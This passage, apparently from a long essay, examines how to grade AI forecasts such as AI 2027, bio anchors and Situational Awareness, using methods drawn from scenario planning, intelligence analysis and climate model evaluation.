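So after almost fifty years of data, it was still not possible to tell a future with a collapse from one without. The runs share most of their equations and diverge strongly only after about 2020. For example, if a mineral would last 100 years at today's rate of use, and use grows by 4% a year, it runs out after about 40 years. With twice as much in the ground, it runs out after about 55. Consumption is identical in both cases for the first 40 years, so in year 30 we could not tell which case we were in, even if a model fit the data perfectly.

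The model's boldest prediction was the order of events, and the comparison hardly tested it. Food and industrial output were supposed to decline before population did, but none of these lasting declines had begun in the years that Turner examined. Similarly, if revenue and computing power grow for two years as an AI scenario forecast, that is weak evidence for the scenario if its rivals predicted the same growth. Milestones are informative where the scenarios' predictions differ.

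### Can a set of scenarios fail?

Critics can fairly object that if scenarios aren't judged on accuracy, planners can never be wrong. They look far-sighted if one of the four stories comes true, and can say they were never predicting if none does. Harvard Business Review (2013) comes close to making both arguments. It credits Shell's planners with having "to some extent envisioned ahead of time" the crises of the 1970s, then explains that their method has never really been about prediction. Shell failed to anticipate the fall of the Berlin Wall, as Schoemaker and Phadnis acknowledge, but that miss is much less famous than its work on the oil shock.

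Planners can reply to their critics that, as Wright and Goodwin recognise, no detailed scenario is likely to come true as a whole, so a strict test of accuracy doesn't show which scenarios were good. Some scenarios, like the three miracles, are useful because they are unbelievable. Scenarios can also fail by the planners' own standard, which is whether they change what managers do. Wack treated the 1972 set as a failure because most managers carried on as before, even though three of the scenarios contained a disruption that then happened.

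That answers the charge that planners can't fail, but a story that persuades a company to do something foolish would still fully meet their standard. The standard also leaves out the predictions that scenarios contain. Wack says of the price rise that his team "knew it would happen", and a predetermined element that doesn't arrive is an error. Graders should therefore treat claims that hold in every story as forecasts and score them for accuracy. Where the stories differ, graders can ask whether the real outcome fell within their range, and how wide that range was.

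### Would a good set have included mathematics first?

This division helps even with a single story that aims at accuracy, as *AI 2027* does, because a grader can ask which other stories its writers should have considered. The invented forecaster, for example, put automated coding before the proof of a famous conjecture. A planner who thought the order mattered could have done what Shell did with the downturn and written one version with coding first, one with the proof first and one with both at about the same time.

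A set of scenarios that includes every possible order of milestones deserves little credit for including the right one, just as a forecaster deserves little for answering 50% when asked which of two milestones will come first. Planners also can't cover every order in a full scenario, because even five milestones can arrive in 120 different orders, far more than the number of stories in a typical set. They have to choose the pairs of milestones whose order would change a decision. For a government, it probably matters more whether AI can find security flaws before it can repair them than whether it proves theorems before it automates coding.

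It is also easy to choose the right pair in hindsight. AI researchers typically thought such a proof was decades away, so a planner who interviewed them in early 2025 would probably have heard that the mathematics-first story was implausible, much as NASA's planners heard about commercial spaceflight. But the researchers surveyed in 2016 had not ruled out early success in mathematics, so a good set of stories, built from the edges of the experts' ranges as well as their medians, could have included it. Most sets would probably have missed it. The forecaster therefore deserves some blame for treating one order as settled, but not much for thinking it more likely.

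*AI 2027* has two endings, but they share the same history up to the point where they split, so they don't offer a range of possible orders for earlier events.

### Signposts, and whether anyone reads them

Planners name signposts and watch for them as events unfold, rather than expecting to choose the right scenario in advance. Schoemaker and Phadnis call this dynamic monitoring. The best signposts give early warning, as rainfall high on a mountain does for a flood in the valley. Tournament organisers can use question clusters for a similar purpose, but planners also decide beforehand what their organisation will do when a signpost appears.

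The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the American armed forces, built such a system. Its staff collected about 100 signals, and every quarter 15 experts rated how relevant they were. The agency then debated the 20 to 30 most relevant. In this way it noticed a slowdown in companies' use of radio tags for tracking goods, and adjusted its plans sooner than it otherwise would have. The filtering matters because long lists produce false alarms. If each of 100 signals had a 5% chance of a false alarm in any quarter, the agency would face about five false alarms a quarter.

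In mathematics, signposts appeared well before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. AI had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad 16 months earlier, and had disproved the conjecture associated with Erdős six months earlier. Six months is enough time to revise a forecast, but not to redesign a doctoral programme. Yet in June 2026, after both signposts had appeared, the few people answering Metaculus' question about a Millennium problem still typically expected to wait more than nine years, far longer than a delay for peer review could explain.

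Schoemaker and Phadnis give an example of people explaining away a warning sign. On 7 December 1941, the captain of an American submarine returning to port heard muffled explosions from the attack on Pearl Harbor, and told his lieutenant commander that someone must be blasting the new road from there to Honolulu. Someone sure that AI would automate coding before it did original mathematics could similarly dismiss the Olympiad medal because exam questions have known answers. Forecasters can guard against this by writing down beforehand which result would count against their scenario. Schoemaker and Phadnis add that the most valuable signals are sometimes those that fit none of the scenarios, because they may mean the whole set needs revising.

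## What can intelligence analysis contribute?

On 19 September 1962, American intelligence agencies completed an estimate of why the Soviet Union was shipping so many weapons to Cuba. The CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962) concludes that the main purpose was to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. The analysts also considered two more threatening possibilities, a submarine base and longer-range nuclear missiles. They thought both were incompatible with Soviet practice, but that the submarine base was more likely. On 14 October, an American spy plane photographed the missile sites. The analysts had been wrong to doubt that missiles would come and wrong to rank them as less likely than a submarine base.

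Tournament organisers score a forecast on its accuracy, and scenario planners ask whether it changed any decisions. Intelligence agencies also ask whether the analysts reasoned well from what they knew at the time. Someone grading an AI scenario faces the same question when a milestone arrives out of order, because the scenario's argument may have been bad, or the argument may have been sound and the order of events unlikely.

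### Sherman Kent's defence

Sherman Kent, who led the board that produced the estimate, argued in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) that his analysts had weighed the evidence with open minds. Observers in Cuba supplied more than a thousand pieces of information in the six months before the photographs. The CIA's inspector general later found eight that could relate to offensive weapons. Kent thought at most three of the eight should have given anyone pause, and none of those had arrived by 19 September.

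Without direct evidence, the analysts reasoned from precedent. Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises, and they must have known how furious Americans were about a communist government in Cuba. The analysts concluded that putting missiles there would be a blunder, and they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". Kent thought events had partly vindicated them, since the United States reacted as strongly as they had expected and the Soviets backed down.

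That last argument is weak, because the estimate's readers needed to know what Khrushchev would do, not whether he would regret it. The rest is close to the "nobody could have known" defence on Tetlock's list, but John McCone, the director of the CIA, did suspect the truth. He was travelling when he received the conclusions. His reply, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram 25591 to McCone, September 20*, suggested that a base in Cuba would give the Soviets such a strong bargaining position that they "might take an unexpected risk".

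McCone had no better evidence than the analysts, so being right doesn't prove that he reasoned better. But a reviewer could have found a gap in the analysts' argument without knowing the outcome. They believed that Moscow wanted to deter an American invasion, but Kent admits that they did not ask whether Moscow might think long-range missiles would deter one better. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, writes that Khrushchev made this calculation, expecting that the United States would not dare to act once the missiles were operational.

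### Should a reviewer ignore the outcome?

The political scientist Robert Jervis studied several intelligence failures for the CIA. His book *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) distinguishes estimates that turned out to be wrong from analysis that was worse than the evidence allowed. He complains that when an estimate is wrong, people often conclude that the reasoning behind it must have been bad.

Jervis's main example is the belief, before the American-led invasion of 2003, that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons before, had the money and technicians to make more, and obstructed international inspectors. Even intelligence services in countries that opposed the war thought he had active programmes. The truth was harder to believe. For example, Iraqi scientists would not account for missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of Saddam's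 palaces and feared his anger. Jervis concludes that better analysts would still have thought Iraq was probably pursuing such weapons, but with much less certainty.

Jervis does not excuse the analysts. They never asked whether Saddam's plans had changed since the 1990s, and they built new judgements on old ones without carrying over the doubts. They were also too reassured by agreement. The CIA thought that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. The Department of Energy's analysts disagreed about the tubes but agreed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. Jervis suspects that they relied on reports of Iraq seeking uranium in Africa. The CIA had discredited those reports, but its cable never reached them because of a technical failure. Anyone who recorded only the two agencies' conclusions would have missed that their reasons conflicted.

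A single outcome is a poor basis for judging a forecast. If the Cuba analysts meant that the chance of missiles was 10%, their Brier score was 0.81, but even a perfect judge of probability would get that score on one in ten questions where the chance was 10%. Wolf makes the same point about Iraq in *Looking Backward and Forward*, and acknowledges that it leaves the problem of how to hold estimators accountable.

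If forecasts are never judged by their outcomes, analysts can defend any mistake by saying their methods were good. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010) reports that many analysts resist having their accuracy measured, partly because excellent analysis can still lead to a wrong forecast. The paper responds that experts are poor judges of their own practices, and cites a study in which doctors who were 80% certain of a pneumonia diagnosis were right only about 18% of the time. The paper recommends scoring accuracy across large collections of forecasts and reserving critical reviews for individual ones.

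This division also makes sense for AI scenarios. One reversed pair of milestones is weak evidence, so the grader has to examine the argument. But if a forecaster keeps giving persuasive reasons for sequences that don't happen, the reasons are probably worse than they look.

Successful forecasts need as much scrutiny as failed ones. Jervis (2017), in *The mother of all post-mortems*, observes that if Saddam had been developing the weapons, few people would have noticed that the intelligence agencies were too certain and had not examined their assumptions. A grader who reviewed only the failed forecasts would not discover that Kokotajlo's Diplomacy forecast got the order right for the wrong reason.

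### Tools for reviewing a wrong sequence

A key assumptions check is a list of what must be true for a conclusion to hold, with the reasons for believing each item. Smith thinks the Cuba analysts, had they made such a list, would have asked how well Moscow understood American anger about Castro. He admits this might not have changed their conclusion, but they could have told readers how much it depended on Moscow's understanding. Nobody can re-examine every assumption, so Jervis suggests concentrating on those that are central to the conclusion, that nobody is already disputing, and that further analysis could clarify. When events happen in an unexpected order, a reviewer can use the list to find the step in the argument that failed.

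Analysts also keep lists of indicators, which work much like a scenario planner's signposts. If an indicator of a late stage appears before those of an earlier stage, the list shows when the forecaster should have begun to doubt the sequence, but not how much. Kent's board reopened an estimate only for firm evidence of a significant change, and Kent thought the reports from early October justified little more than softening "highly unlikely" and adding a warning.

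Indicators that fail to appear matter as well. In the last month before the Iraq war, Saddam cooperated with the inspectors and they still found no weapons programmes. Jervis calls it a puzzle that neither American nor British intelligence revised its estimates. An indicator list for an AI scenario should therefore give dates by which an event's absence will count against the scenario.

The third tool, analysis of competing hypotheses, uses a table with a column for each possible explanation and a row for each piece of evidence. The analyst marks which evidence conflicts with which explanation. Evidence that fits every explanation does not help the analyst choose between them. The air defences arriving in Cuba, for example, could have protected either Castro's government or a missile base. In this method, a wrong sequence is a single piece of evidence, which may count heavily against one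 explanation and not at all against another.

### Why expect coding before mathematics?

Suppose the invented forecaster of early 2025 had listed the assumptions behind the claim that AI would automate coding before it did original mathematics. The list might have looked like this:

| Assumption | Status after the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| AI must automate coding before it can do original mathematics | Failed |
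| Work that is harder for people is harder for AI | Failed for this pair |
| Practice on problems with known answers won't lead to original proofs | Doubtful |
| Companies will put more effort into coding than into mathematics | Not tested |
| AI that writes good code will soon be able to replace engineers | Still open |

Only the first assumption is a strict rule, so one exception can refute it. The second is a tendency, and a forecaster could reasonably trust it less but still use it for other tasks. The third resembles Todd's expectation of a large gap between difficult exam problems and original insights. The proof counts against this assumption but doesn't show what kind of training made the difference. The fourth may well be true, in which case effort alone did not decide the order.

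The last assumption concerns coding. The forecaster expected an automated coder at the end of December 2026, so coding was not yet late when Alpöge released the proof on 20 November. The predicted order was wrong because mathematics came 13 months early, and a reviewer who looked only for mistakes about coding would have missed the cause.

The exact wording of an assumption also matters. If the forecaster had assumed that AI could not choose a promising approach to a famous problem without human help, this proof would not have refuted the assumption, because Alpöge chose the approach.

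The assumptions also suggest competing explanations for the order in which capabilities arrive. The next table shows how well three of them fit the evidence from the 2016 expert survey, Cotra's predictions and the proof.

| Evidence | Coding must come first | Ease of automatic checking decides | Difficulty for people decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Riemann proof came before an automated coder | Conflicts | Fits | Conflicts |
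| AI was late at Angry Birds | No bearing | Conflicts | Conflicts |
| AI was early at answering open-ended questions | No bearing | Conflicts | No bearing |
| Cotra had heard of no AI-planned wedding by August | No bearing | Fits | Conflicts |

Counting conflicts would give the wrong answer here. The first explanation has only one, against two for the second and three for the third, but that one conflict refutes it. It has so few because it makes no prediction about games or weddings. The other two describe tendencies and could each be part of the truth. A reviewer therefore has to judge how badly each piece of evidence damages an explanation, since the table doesn't measure this.

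Smith argues that analysts need some structured technique of this kind because knowing about mental traps doesn't prevent them. That is plausible, but his evidence is a case history, not a test. Tetlock and Mellers (2014) recall in *Judging political judgment* that a 2010 National Academy report urged the American government to start testing the analytical methods it routinely buys.

### How accurate are intelligence forecasts?

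Most intelligence organisations do not track how accurate their forecasts are, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021). One exception was a Canadian unit of 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa, who attached numerical probabilities to forecasts in the internal versions of their reports.

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 of these forecasts, from March 2005 to December 2011. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.074, while always forecasting the overall frequency of the events would have scored 0.24. They were also too cautious. When they gave an event a 75% chance, for instance, they would have done better to say 90%.

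About a fifth of the forecasts with numbers had no clear outcome, usually because the wording was too imprecise. Giving these cases partial marks worsened the average score only to 0.090, so leaving them out does not explain the good result. A later study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), could score 2,013 of its 3,622 forecasts and again found them accurate but underconfident.

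These results reflect well on the analysts, but they don't show that good reasoning produces accurate long-range scenarios. Tetlock and Mellers point out that 59% of the forecasts in the first study looked less than six months ahead and 96% less than a year. More than half earned a nearly perfect score of 0 or 0.01, which suggests that many of the questions were easy. Experts rated each question's difficulty only afterwards, when events that had happened may have seemed easier to foresee than they were.

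Mandel and Barnes also did not score conditional or explanatory judgements, the kind of claim that matters most in a scenario. Of the 3,881 judgements in the reports, 15% were conditional ("if this happens, that is likely") and another 25% explained why something had happened. The results therefore show that the analysts were good at predicting events, but not whether they understood the causes.

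### Turning words into probabilities

Few scenarios come with numbers, but a grader can ask readers to supply them. Lehner and colleagues gave five reviewers a 2007 American intelligence estimate, which judged that outside actors were "not likely to be a major driver of violence" in Iraq. The reviewers interpreted this as a chance of between 70% and 85% that outsiders would not be a major driver, with an average of 79%. Widely different numbers would have been a sign that the sentence was too vague to mean much.

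Other experts then judged what had happened, without seeing the forecasts or the inferred probabilities. On this question, one expert was sure that the forecast had failed, and another could not answer because "major driver" was too unclear.

The researchers applied the method to ten documents from American intelligence and private forecasting companies, which contained 144 events whose outcomes the experts could assess. Of the 34 events with an inferred probability of about 80%, 28 (82%) happened. Of the 15 at about 60%, seven (47%) happened. Events forecast in stronger wording generally happened more often, and the inferred probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of about ten percentage points. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues later extended the work to fourteen documents in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (2012).

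Readers of an AI scenario could do the same for order by estimating, for each pair of milestones, how sure the text makes them that one will come first. They should also read what the writers say about their own uncertainty, because a story describes even its least certain steps as though they happened. Readers who saw only the story of *AI 2027* would probably infer far more confidence than its writers had.

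Readers who infer probabilities from a text may put their own opinions into them. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, used probabilities that readers inferred from intelligence reports to compare the reports with a market where people trade on their forecasts. A reply, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, objects that the inferred probabilities correlated strongly with the readers' own forecasts. If so, a reader who knows that mathematics came first may see doubts about the order of capabilities in a text that expressed none.

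### Hindsight bias and blind grading

Psychologists call this influence of a known outcome hindsight bias, and Baruch Fischhoff published an early study of it in 1975. It affects forecasters' memories as well as reviewers' judgements. Lehner and colleagues cite Tetlock's finding that experts' memories of their own probabilities moved about 10% to 15% towards what happened. Someone who gave an event a 60% chance might remember saying 70% if it happened and 50% if it didn't. Vague words make such misremembering easier. The researchers suspect that analysts who wrote that something "may occur" later remember having meant "probably" or "probably not", depending on the outcome.

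Fixing the text in advance deals with the memory problem. A grader should work from a dated copy of the scenario and list its claims before checking any of them. But a fixed text can still be interpreted in several ways, as the Diplomacy forecast was, so it also helps to divide the work between two groups. One reads the scenario and decides what it predicted, and the other, which hasn't read it, decides what happened and when.

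Having several people grade the same forecasts independently can show how much the scores depend on personal judgement. In the Canadian study, two experts each assessed 50 of the forecasts and agreed on 90% of them. If graders of *What 2026 looks like* agreed equally often, they would disagree about three or four of the 35 marks in the LessWrong evaluation, enough to change the share of correct predictions by several percentage points.

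### When everyone knows how it turned out

Adding graders does not remove a bias that they all share. Suppose each grader estimates how likely it seemed in early 2025 that mathematics would come first. Hindsight makes every estimate 10 percentage points too high, and each estimate also has a random error, typically 10 points. Averaging 25 estimates cuts the typical random error to 2 points but leaves the shared error at 10.

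Reviewers who don't know the outcome would solve this, but they are hard to find because anyone who follows AI closely enough to judge the forecaster's reasoning has almost certainly heard about the Riemann proof. A language model whose training data ends in early 2025 would not know about the proof, and could help infer how confident a scenario sounds. However, o3-mini gave Kokotajlo's predictions poor marks, which is a reason not to rely on such a model alone to judge the reasoning.

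Human reviewers can at least imagine that coding had come first and ask which of their criticisms would still apply. They could still fairly complain that the forecaster gave no reason why mathematics had to come later. But it might not have occurred to anyone to say that the forecaster should have seen that computers can check proofs, since computers can test code too. This exercise will catch some unfair criticisms but not all of them, because reviewers can't fully set aside what they know.

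Hindsight also affects which forecasts people review. The Riemann proof has drawn attention to scenarios that put mathematics late in the order, and few people will look as hard at a forecast that got the order right by luck. A grader can reduce this problem by using a rule to choose scenarios, such as taking every detailed AI scenario from a given year.

Reviewers can avoid hindsight completely only if they judge a forecast before its outcome is known. Kokotajlo's team has published its reasons for expecting an automated coder around 2028. Reviewers could assess those reasons now, record their verdicts, and leave the verdicts unchanged until an automated coder exists or the date passes.

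## How can a sound causal story be told from a lucky one?

It is hard to judge a forecaster's reasons once the outcome is known, and many scenarios give few reasons. But a grader can also test the causal story against events by correcting the scenario's inputs, finding the part that failed, comparing the result with what other people expected at the time, and allowing for how many people made forecasts. The best example of correcting inputs comes from climate science, where a forecast can go wrong in two separate ways.

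### Old climate models with the right emissions

A climate model turns a forecast of forcing, the extra heating from greenhouse gases and other influences, into a forecast of temperature. Forcing depends on emissions, which depend on economic growth, technology and policy, and nobody expects climate scientists to predict those. How temperature responds to forcing depends on physics. A model with perfect physics will still give the wrong temperature if it is given a bad emissions forecast.

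Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, graded 17 projections from 1970 to 2001 in two ways. One compared the forecast warming with the warming that followed. The other compared warming per unit of forcing. For each model and for the real world, they fitted a line to temperature against forcing, then multiplied its slope by 3.7 watts per square metre, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

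implied warming = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

A projection passed if the 95% confidence interval for its difference from the observations included zero. Ten of the 17 projections passed on warming over time, and 14 on warming per unit of forcing.

The best-known projection to benefit was a 1988 one by James Hansen and colleagues, which featured in testimony to Congress. Its middle scenario, which they thought the most plausible, overestimated warming by about 54%, but it also assumed that forcing would grow 27% faster than it did. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 shows that the model was about 21% too warm for the forcing it assumed, which is within the margin of error. Wrong emissions therefore explain slightly more than half of the miss.

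The same correction can expose a lucky forecast. A 1970 projection by J. Murray Mitchell was among the most accurate on temperature, scoring 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. When judged on warming per unit of forcing, its score fell to 0.41, and it was the only projection to go from a pass to a fail. Gavin Schmidt, one of the four researchers, explains in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019) that Mitchell assumed a climate that was too sensitive and forcing that was too low, and the two errors cancelled out.

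Across the 17 projections, the correction raised eight scores, lowered eight and left one unchanged. The average score was 0.69 both with and without the correction. That is reassuring, because a forecaster who chooses which inputs to correct will naturally start with the ones that made the forecast look bad.

The economist Ross McKitrick (2020) argues that the researchers still missed some luck. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the early 1990s, which made the warming after 1988 look steeper. Removing the effects of the eruption and of El Niño cuts the observed trend from 0.20 to 0.15 degrees a decade. Hansen's middle scenario, at 0.28, is statistically compatible with 0.20 but not with 0.15. McKitrick's demand for symmetry is reasonable, although he finds that the two observed trends do not differ significantly.

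He also considers the records too short to measure the climate's response. With his preferred method, the margin of error includes a response of zero. This is weaker evidence against the models, because he concedes that the method discards a lot of information, and almost any model would pass with such a wide margin.

Rerunning a forecast also has limits. It can correct for an input that was somewhat wrong, but not for a scenario whose assumptions were far from what happened. In Hansen's lowest scenario, forcing hardly changes after 2000. This scenario failed even though it used the same physics as his other two, which passed. It failed because the method assumes that temperature rises in proportion to forcing, which breaks down when the assumed forcing is so unlike the real one.

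In an AI scenario, the inputs are things like money and chips, and the counterpart of the physics is how capabilities follow from them. Computing power in 2025 grew about as fast as *AI 2027* forecast, so correcting that input would not explain the slow growth in coding scores or in AI's contribution to research. Those errors are therefore in the scenario's account of how inputs lead to capabilities. A general correction to computing power would not fix a wrong order either, because it would change the pace of every milestone alike. A forecaster who wrongly put coding before mathematics could attribute the error to the inputs only by showing that mathematics received more effort than the forecast assumed.

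### Finding the part that failed

Cotra's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, known as "bio anchors", forecast when AI would match human abilities, with a central estimate in the 2050s. The forecast was based on effective compute, which is the computing power available to train an AI multiplied by how efficiently researchers can use it. Cotra made five guesses, based on biology, about how much effective compute human-level AI would need. One started from the computation in a human brain. She then took a weighted average of the guesses and projected when the available effective compute would reach it.

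*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) checks Cotra's inputs one at a time. She was close on how much companies would spend and how quickly hardware would get cheaper. But she assumed that better algorithms would make training 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. Effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of 3.6.

A simplified version of the calculation shows how much each error mattered. It assumes steady growth and a requirement a trillion times the starting point, roughly the gap Alexander mentions.

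| Inputs | Growth per year | Time to reach the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 3.6 times | 21.6 years |
| Algorithmic progress of 68% a year | 4.7 times | 18.0 years |
| Algorithmic progress of 200% a year | 8.3 times | 13.1 years |
| All inputs corrected | 10.7 times | 11.7 years |

Correcting algorithmic progress alone removes about 86% of the error. Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this input. Her main source was a paper on image recognition, which found that the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months (the 68% in the second row). She assumed slower progress than that, partly because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for a capability that doesn't exist yet. According to Alexander, later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and image recognition was an easy one.

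Alexander adds that a 2023 version of Tom Davidson's model, which had forecast human-level AI in 2043, gives 2030 when rerun with measured growth rates. Many current forecasts agree with that date, but no event has yet confirmed it. In one such rerun, from 2025, correcting the growth rates moved the forecast date for automating the whole economy only from 2040 to late 2034. The date moved to late 2028 after the author also assumed that the AI of 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. That assumption depends on judgement and on knowing how AI had developed, so the rerun did more than replace wrong inputs with measured ones.

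One researcher gives a different explanation in the replies to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI. The researcher thinks Cotra's dates were too late mainly because she left out the effect of AI speeding up AI research. Alexander disagrees because that effect had barely begun when he wrote. METR's later findings at Anthropic suggest that the effect matters now, but it can't explain much of the error between 2020 and 2025, so both could be right about different years.

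### Did the conclusion come first?

Correcting one input is a fair test only if the forecaster would have left the others alone. But one reader of Alexander's review suggested that social pressure might have settled Cotra's conclusion in advance, and that if she had started with faster algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. In 2022 she moved her central estimate to 2040, in the same direction as opinion around her, and attributed the change mostly to further thought and conversation, not to events.

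Alexander replied that Cotra had little choice, since only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed. The reader answered that her 2022 revision made about five changes, none of which simply raised the algorithmic progress input, so the model could have produced other dates.

The reader has shown that Cotra could have reached a different date, but not that pressure stopped her from doing so. If a forecaster leans towards a conclusion, the errors should tend to point the same way. Alexander says that the smaller errors in the report all shared the direction of the large one, but four independent errors would all point the same way one time in eight. The direction of the errors also greatly affects the result. If five numbers in a product are each wrong by a factor of two, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 4.7 if the errors are independent, and by a factor of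 32 if they all point the same way.

In his post, Yudkowsky makes the broader accusation that a belief in distant dates controlled Open Philanthropy's funding. Someone who helped build Davidson's faster model replied that its basic argument existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021, and that the report was almost final before ChatGPT came out. This is good evidence that the organisation didn't wait for public opinion to change before taking earlier dates seriously, but it is weak evidence of what influenced Cotra's choices in 2020.

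A LessWrong rebuttal of Alexander rejects any attempt to repair Cotra's report. One of Cotra's five guesses was the computation in every animal brain throughout evolution, more than 90% of it in nematode worms. The critic thinks this has nothing to do with how humans evolved, and that a method capable of producing it is detached from reality. Alexander had argued that the guess does no harm, because the highest and lowest guesses cancel out and the most plausible one alone gives nearly the same date. The critic replies that if an economist's growth forecast allowed for both the Second Coming and an alien landing, nobody would trust the rest of it just because those two cancelled out.

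The critic also thinks Alexander underrates the discovery that models do better when they compute for longer before answering. The critic estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much computing power in training as GPT-4, while earlier generations used about a hundred times as much as their predecessors. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that if the existing approach were slow, somebody would find a faster one. Alexander credits him for that reasoning but considers the discovery too small to count as a new approach.

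Cotra's claim that computing power would drive AI progress was controversial in 2020 and has held up well. A single grade would hide this, and the critic goes too far in calling the report bad because its conclusion was wrong. But the critic is right to be suspicious of the biological guesses. The rerun doesn't test them at all, because measured growth shows how fast AI is moving but not how far it has to go.

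### Beating what people already expected

A correct causal claim earns little credit if everyone already believed it. The scores for climate models use a baseline of no change in temperature. That was a plausible forecast in the early 1970s, when many people thought the world had been cooling for decades. By the 1990s, a forecaster could have beaten it by extending the recent trend, so the same score is less impressive for a forecast made then.

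A grader can measure the difference when forecasts are given as probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives an event an 85% chance and it happens. If well-informed contemporaries gave it 80%, the forecaster's probability was only 1.06 times theirs. If they gave it 20%, it was 4.25 times theirs. The forecaster's Brier score is the same in both cases, but the forecast was much better than theirs only in the second.

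Kokotajlo recalls that insiders already found much of *What 2026 looks like* plausible. When a reader asked whether his advantage had been insight or just attention to the right subject, he replied that the two are hard to separate. In his experience, the best way to make unusually good predictions is to notice what matters before others do, then extrapolate in a fairly basic way. That is a skill, but the advantage shrinks as more people pay attention. The same reader found nothing surprising in *AI 2027*, so its early successes probably deserve less credit than similar successes from predictions made in 2021.

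A grader should look for the baseline in dated surveys, prediction markets and rival scenarios, not in people's memories. Such records may not exist for small groups of insiders.

### Ten lucky forecasters

Suppose 200 people write AI scenarios, and each has a 5% chance of looking prescient by luck. About ten will. If their luck is independent, the chance that none does is less than 1 in 25,000. Readers will remember the ten and forget the other 190, so an impressive scenario is much weaker evidence than it seems.

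Now suppose that ten of the 200 writers are skilled and have a 50% chance of looking prescient. On average, five of them will, along with 9.5 of the other 190, so a prescient-looking writer picked at random has only a 34% chance of being skilled. If all the writers who looked prescient write a second scenario, with the same chances, 84% of those who look prescient twice will be skilled.

*AI 2027* is a better test of Kokotajlo's skill than his first scenario, which many people know about only because it did well. But the two scenarios aren't fully independent, because both forecast rapid progress. A decade of it would make both look accurate, along with every other forecast of rapid progress. *AI 2027* is therefore more useful for testing claims that don't depend on pace.

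Hausfather and colleagues reduced this problem by searching the literature for every early projection that gave both future temperatures and future forcing. Someone who started from the most famous success might have chosen J. S. Sawyer's 1972 projection. Schmidt calls it the most accurate early projection on temperature and forcing together, but considers that accuracy "somewhat fortuitous". Graders of AI scenarios would need to do a similar search that includes forgotten scenarios.

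### The record of *Situational Awareness*

*Situational Awareness* is a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. Like a scenario, it has dated milestones and a causal argument running from computing power to superintelligence. A summary in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024) calls artificial general intelligence by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Aschenbrenner expected computing power and algorithmic efficiency each to grow about 3.2-fold a year (half an order of magnitude), with further gains from turning chatbots into agents.

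These inputs are nearly the same as those in bio anchors, so both forecasts can be compared with the Epoch AI estimates that Alexander used.

| Growth per year | Computing power | Algorithms | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio anchors (2020) | 2.8 times | 1.3 times | 3.6 times |
| *Situational Awareness* (2024) | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| Epoch AI's estimate | 3.6 times | 3.0 times | 10.7 times |

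Aschenbrenner came much closer. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his predictions, calls the framework "unusually well calibrated". But he was extending trends four years later, with far more data. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) describes the essay as a "synthesis of high-level Silicon Valley conversations". If so, his growth rates show that he listened to the right people and took them seriously, but not that he knew something they didn't.

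An audit after one year found Aschenbrenner's pace "roughly supported". Investment, chip production and electricity use were on schedule, but revenue was several months behind. The largest publicly known training clusters had 100,000 to 150,000 advanced chips, while his trend implied about 300,000. The evidence on algorithms was too vague to be much of a test. The auditor thought anything from 0.2 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year (1.6 to 6.3 times) was plausible, so a forecast of half Aschenbrenner's rate would also have passed.

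The choice of grading date also mattered. A March 2026 review, for which Claude did most of the analysis, named AI revenue as his clearest miss. He had forecast $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the most generous figure was $60 billion. Readers objected that the deadline was still months away and that the error was less than a factor of two. Todd reports that Anthropic alone was earning about $65 billion a year by September. A path that doubles every six months and reaches $100 billion in mid-2026 would have reached $65 billion in March, so this part of the forecast was about six months late.

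A scorecard at the two-year mark graded eight predictions. Those about model capabilities, effective compute and investment were on track, and investment had grown even faster than he forecast. The predictions of artificial general intelligence by 2027 and a government project to build it were still open, and those about an intelligence explosion and superintelligence were not yet due. Only the prediction that open models would fall behind was marked wrong.

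### Would open models fall behind?

Anyone can download an open model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027" Don't Include Open Source AI* quotes Aschenbrenner calling open models "pretty good" in 2024 but expecting this to change "fairly dramatically in the next couple years". He reasoned that nearly all progress on the best algorithms was now happening inside a few companies that no longer published it. In *Lock down the labs*, his essay's chapter on security, he warned that American investment would not matter if China could steal the weights or the key algorithmic secrets.

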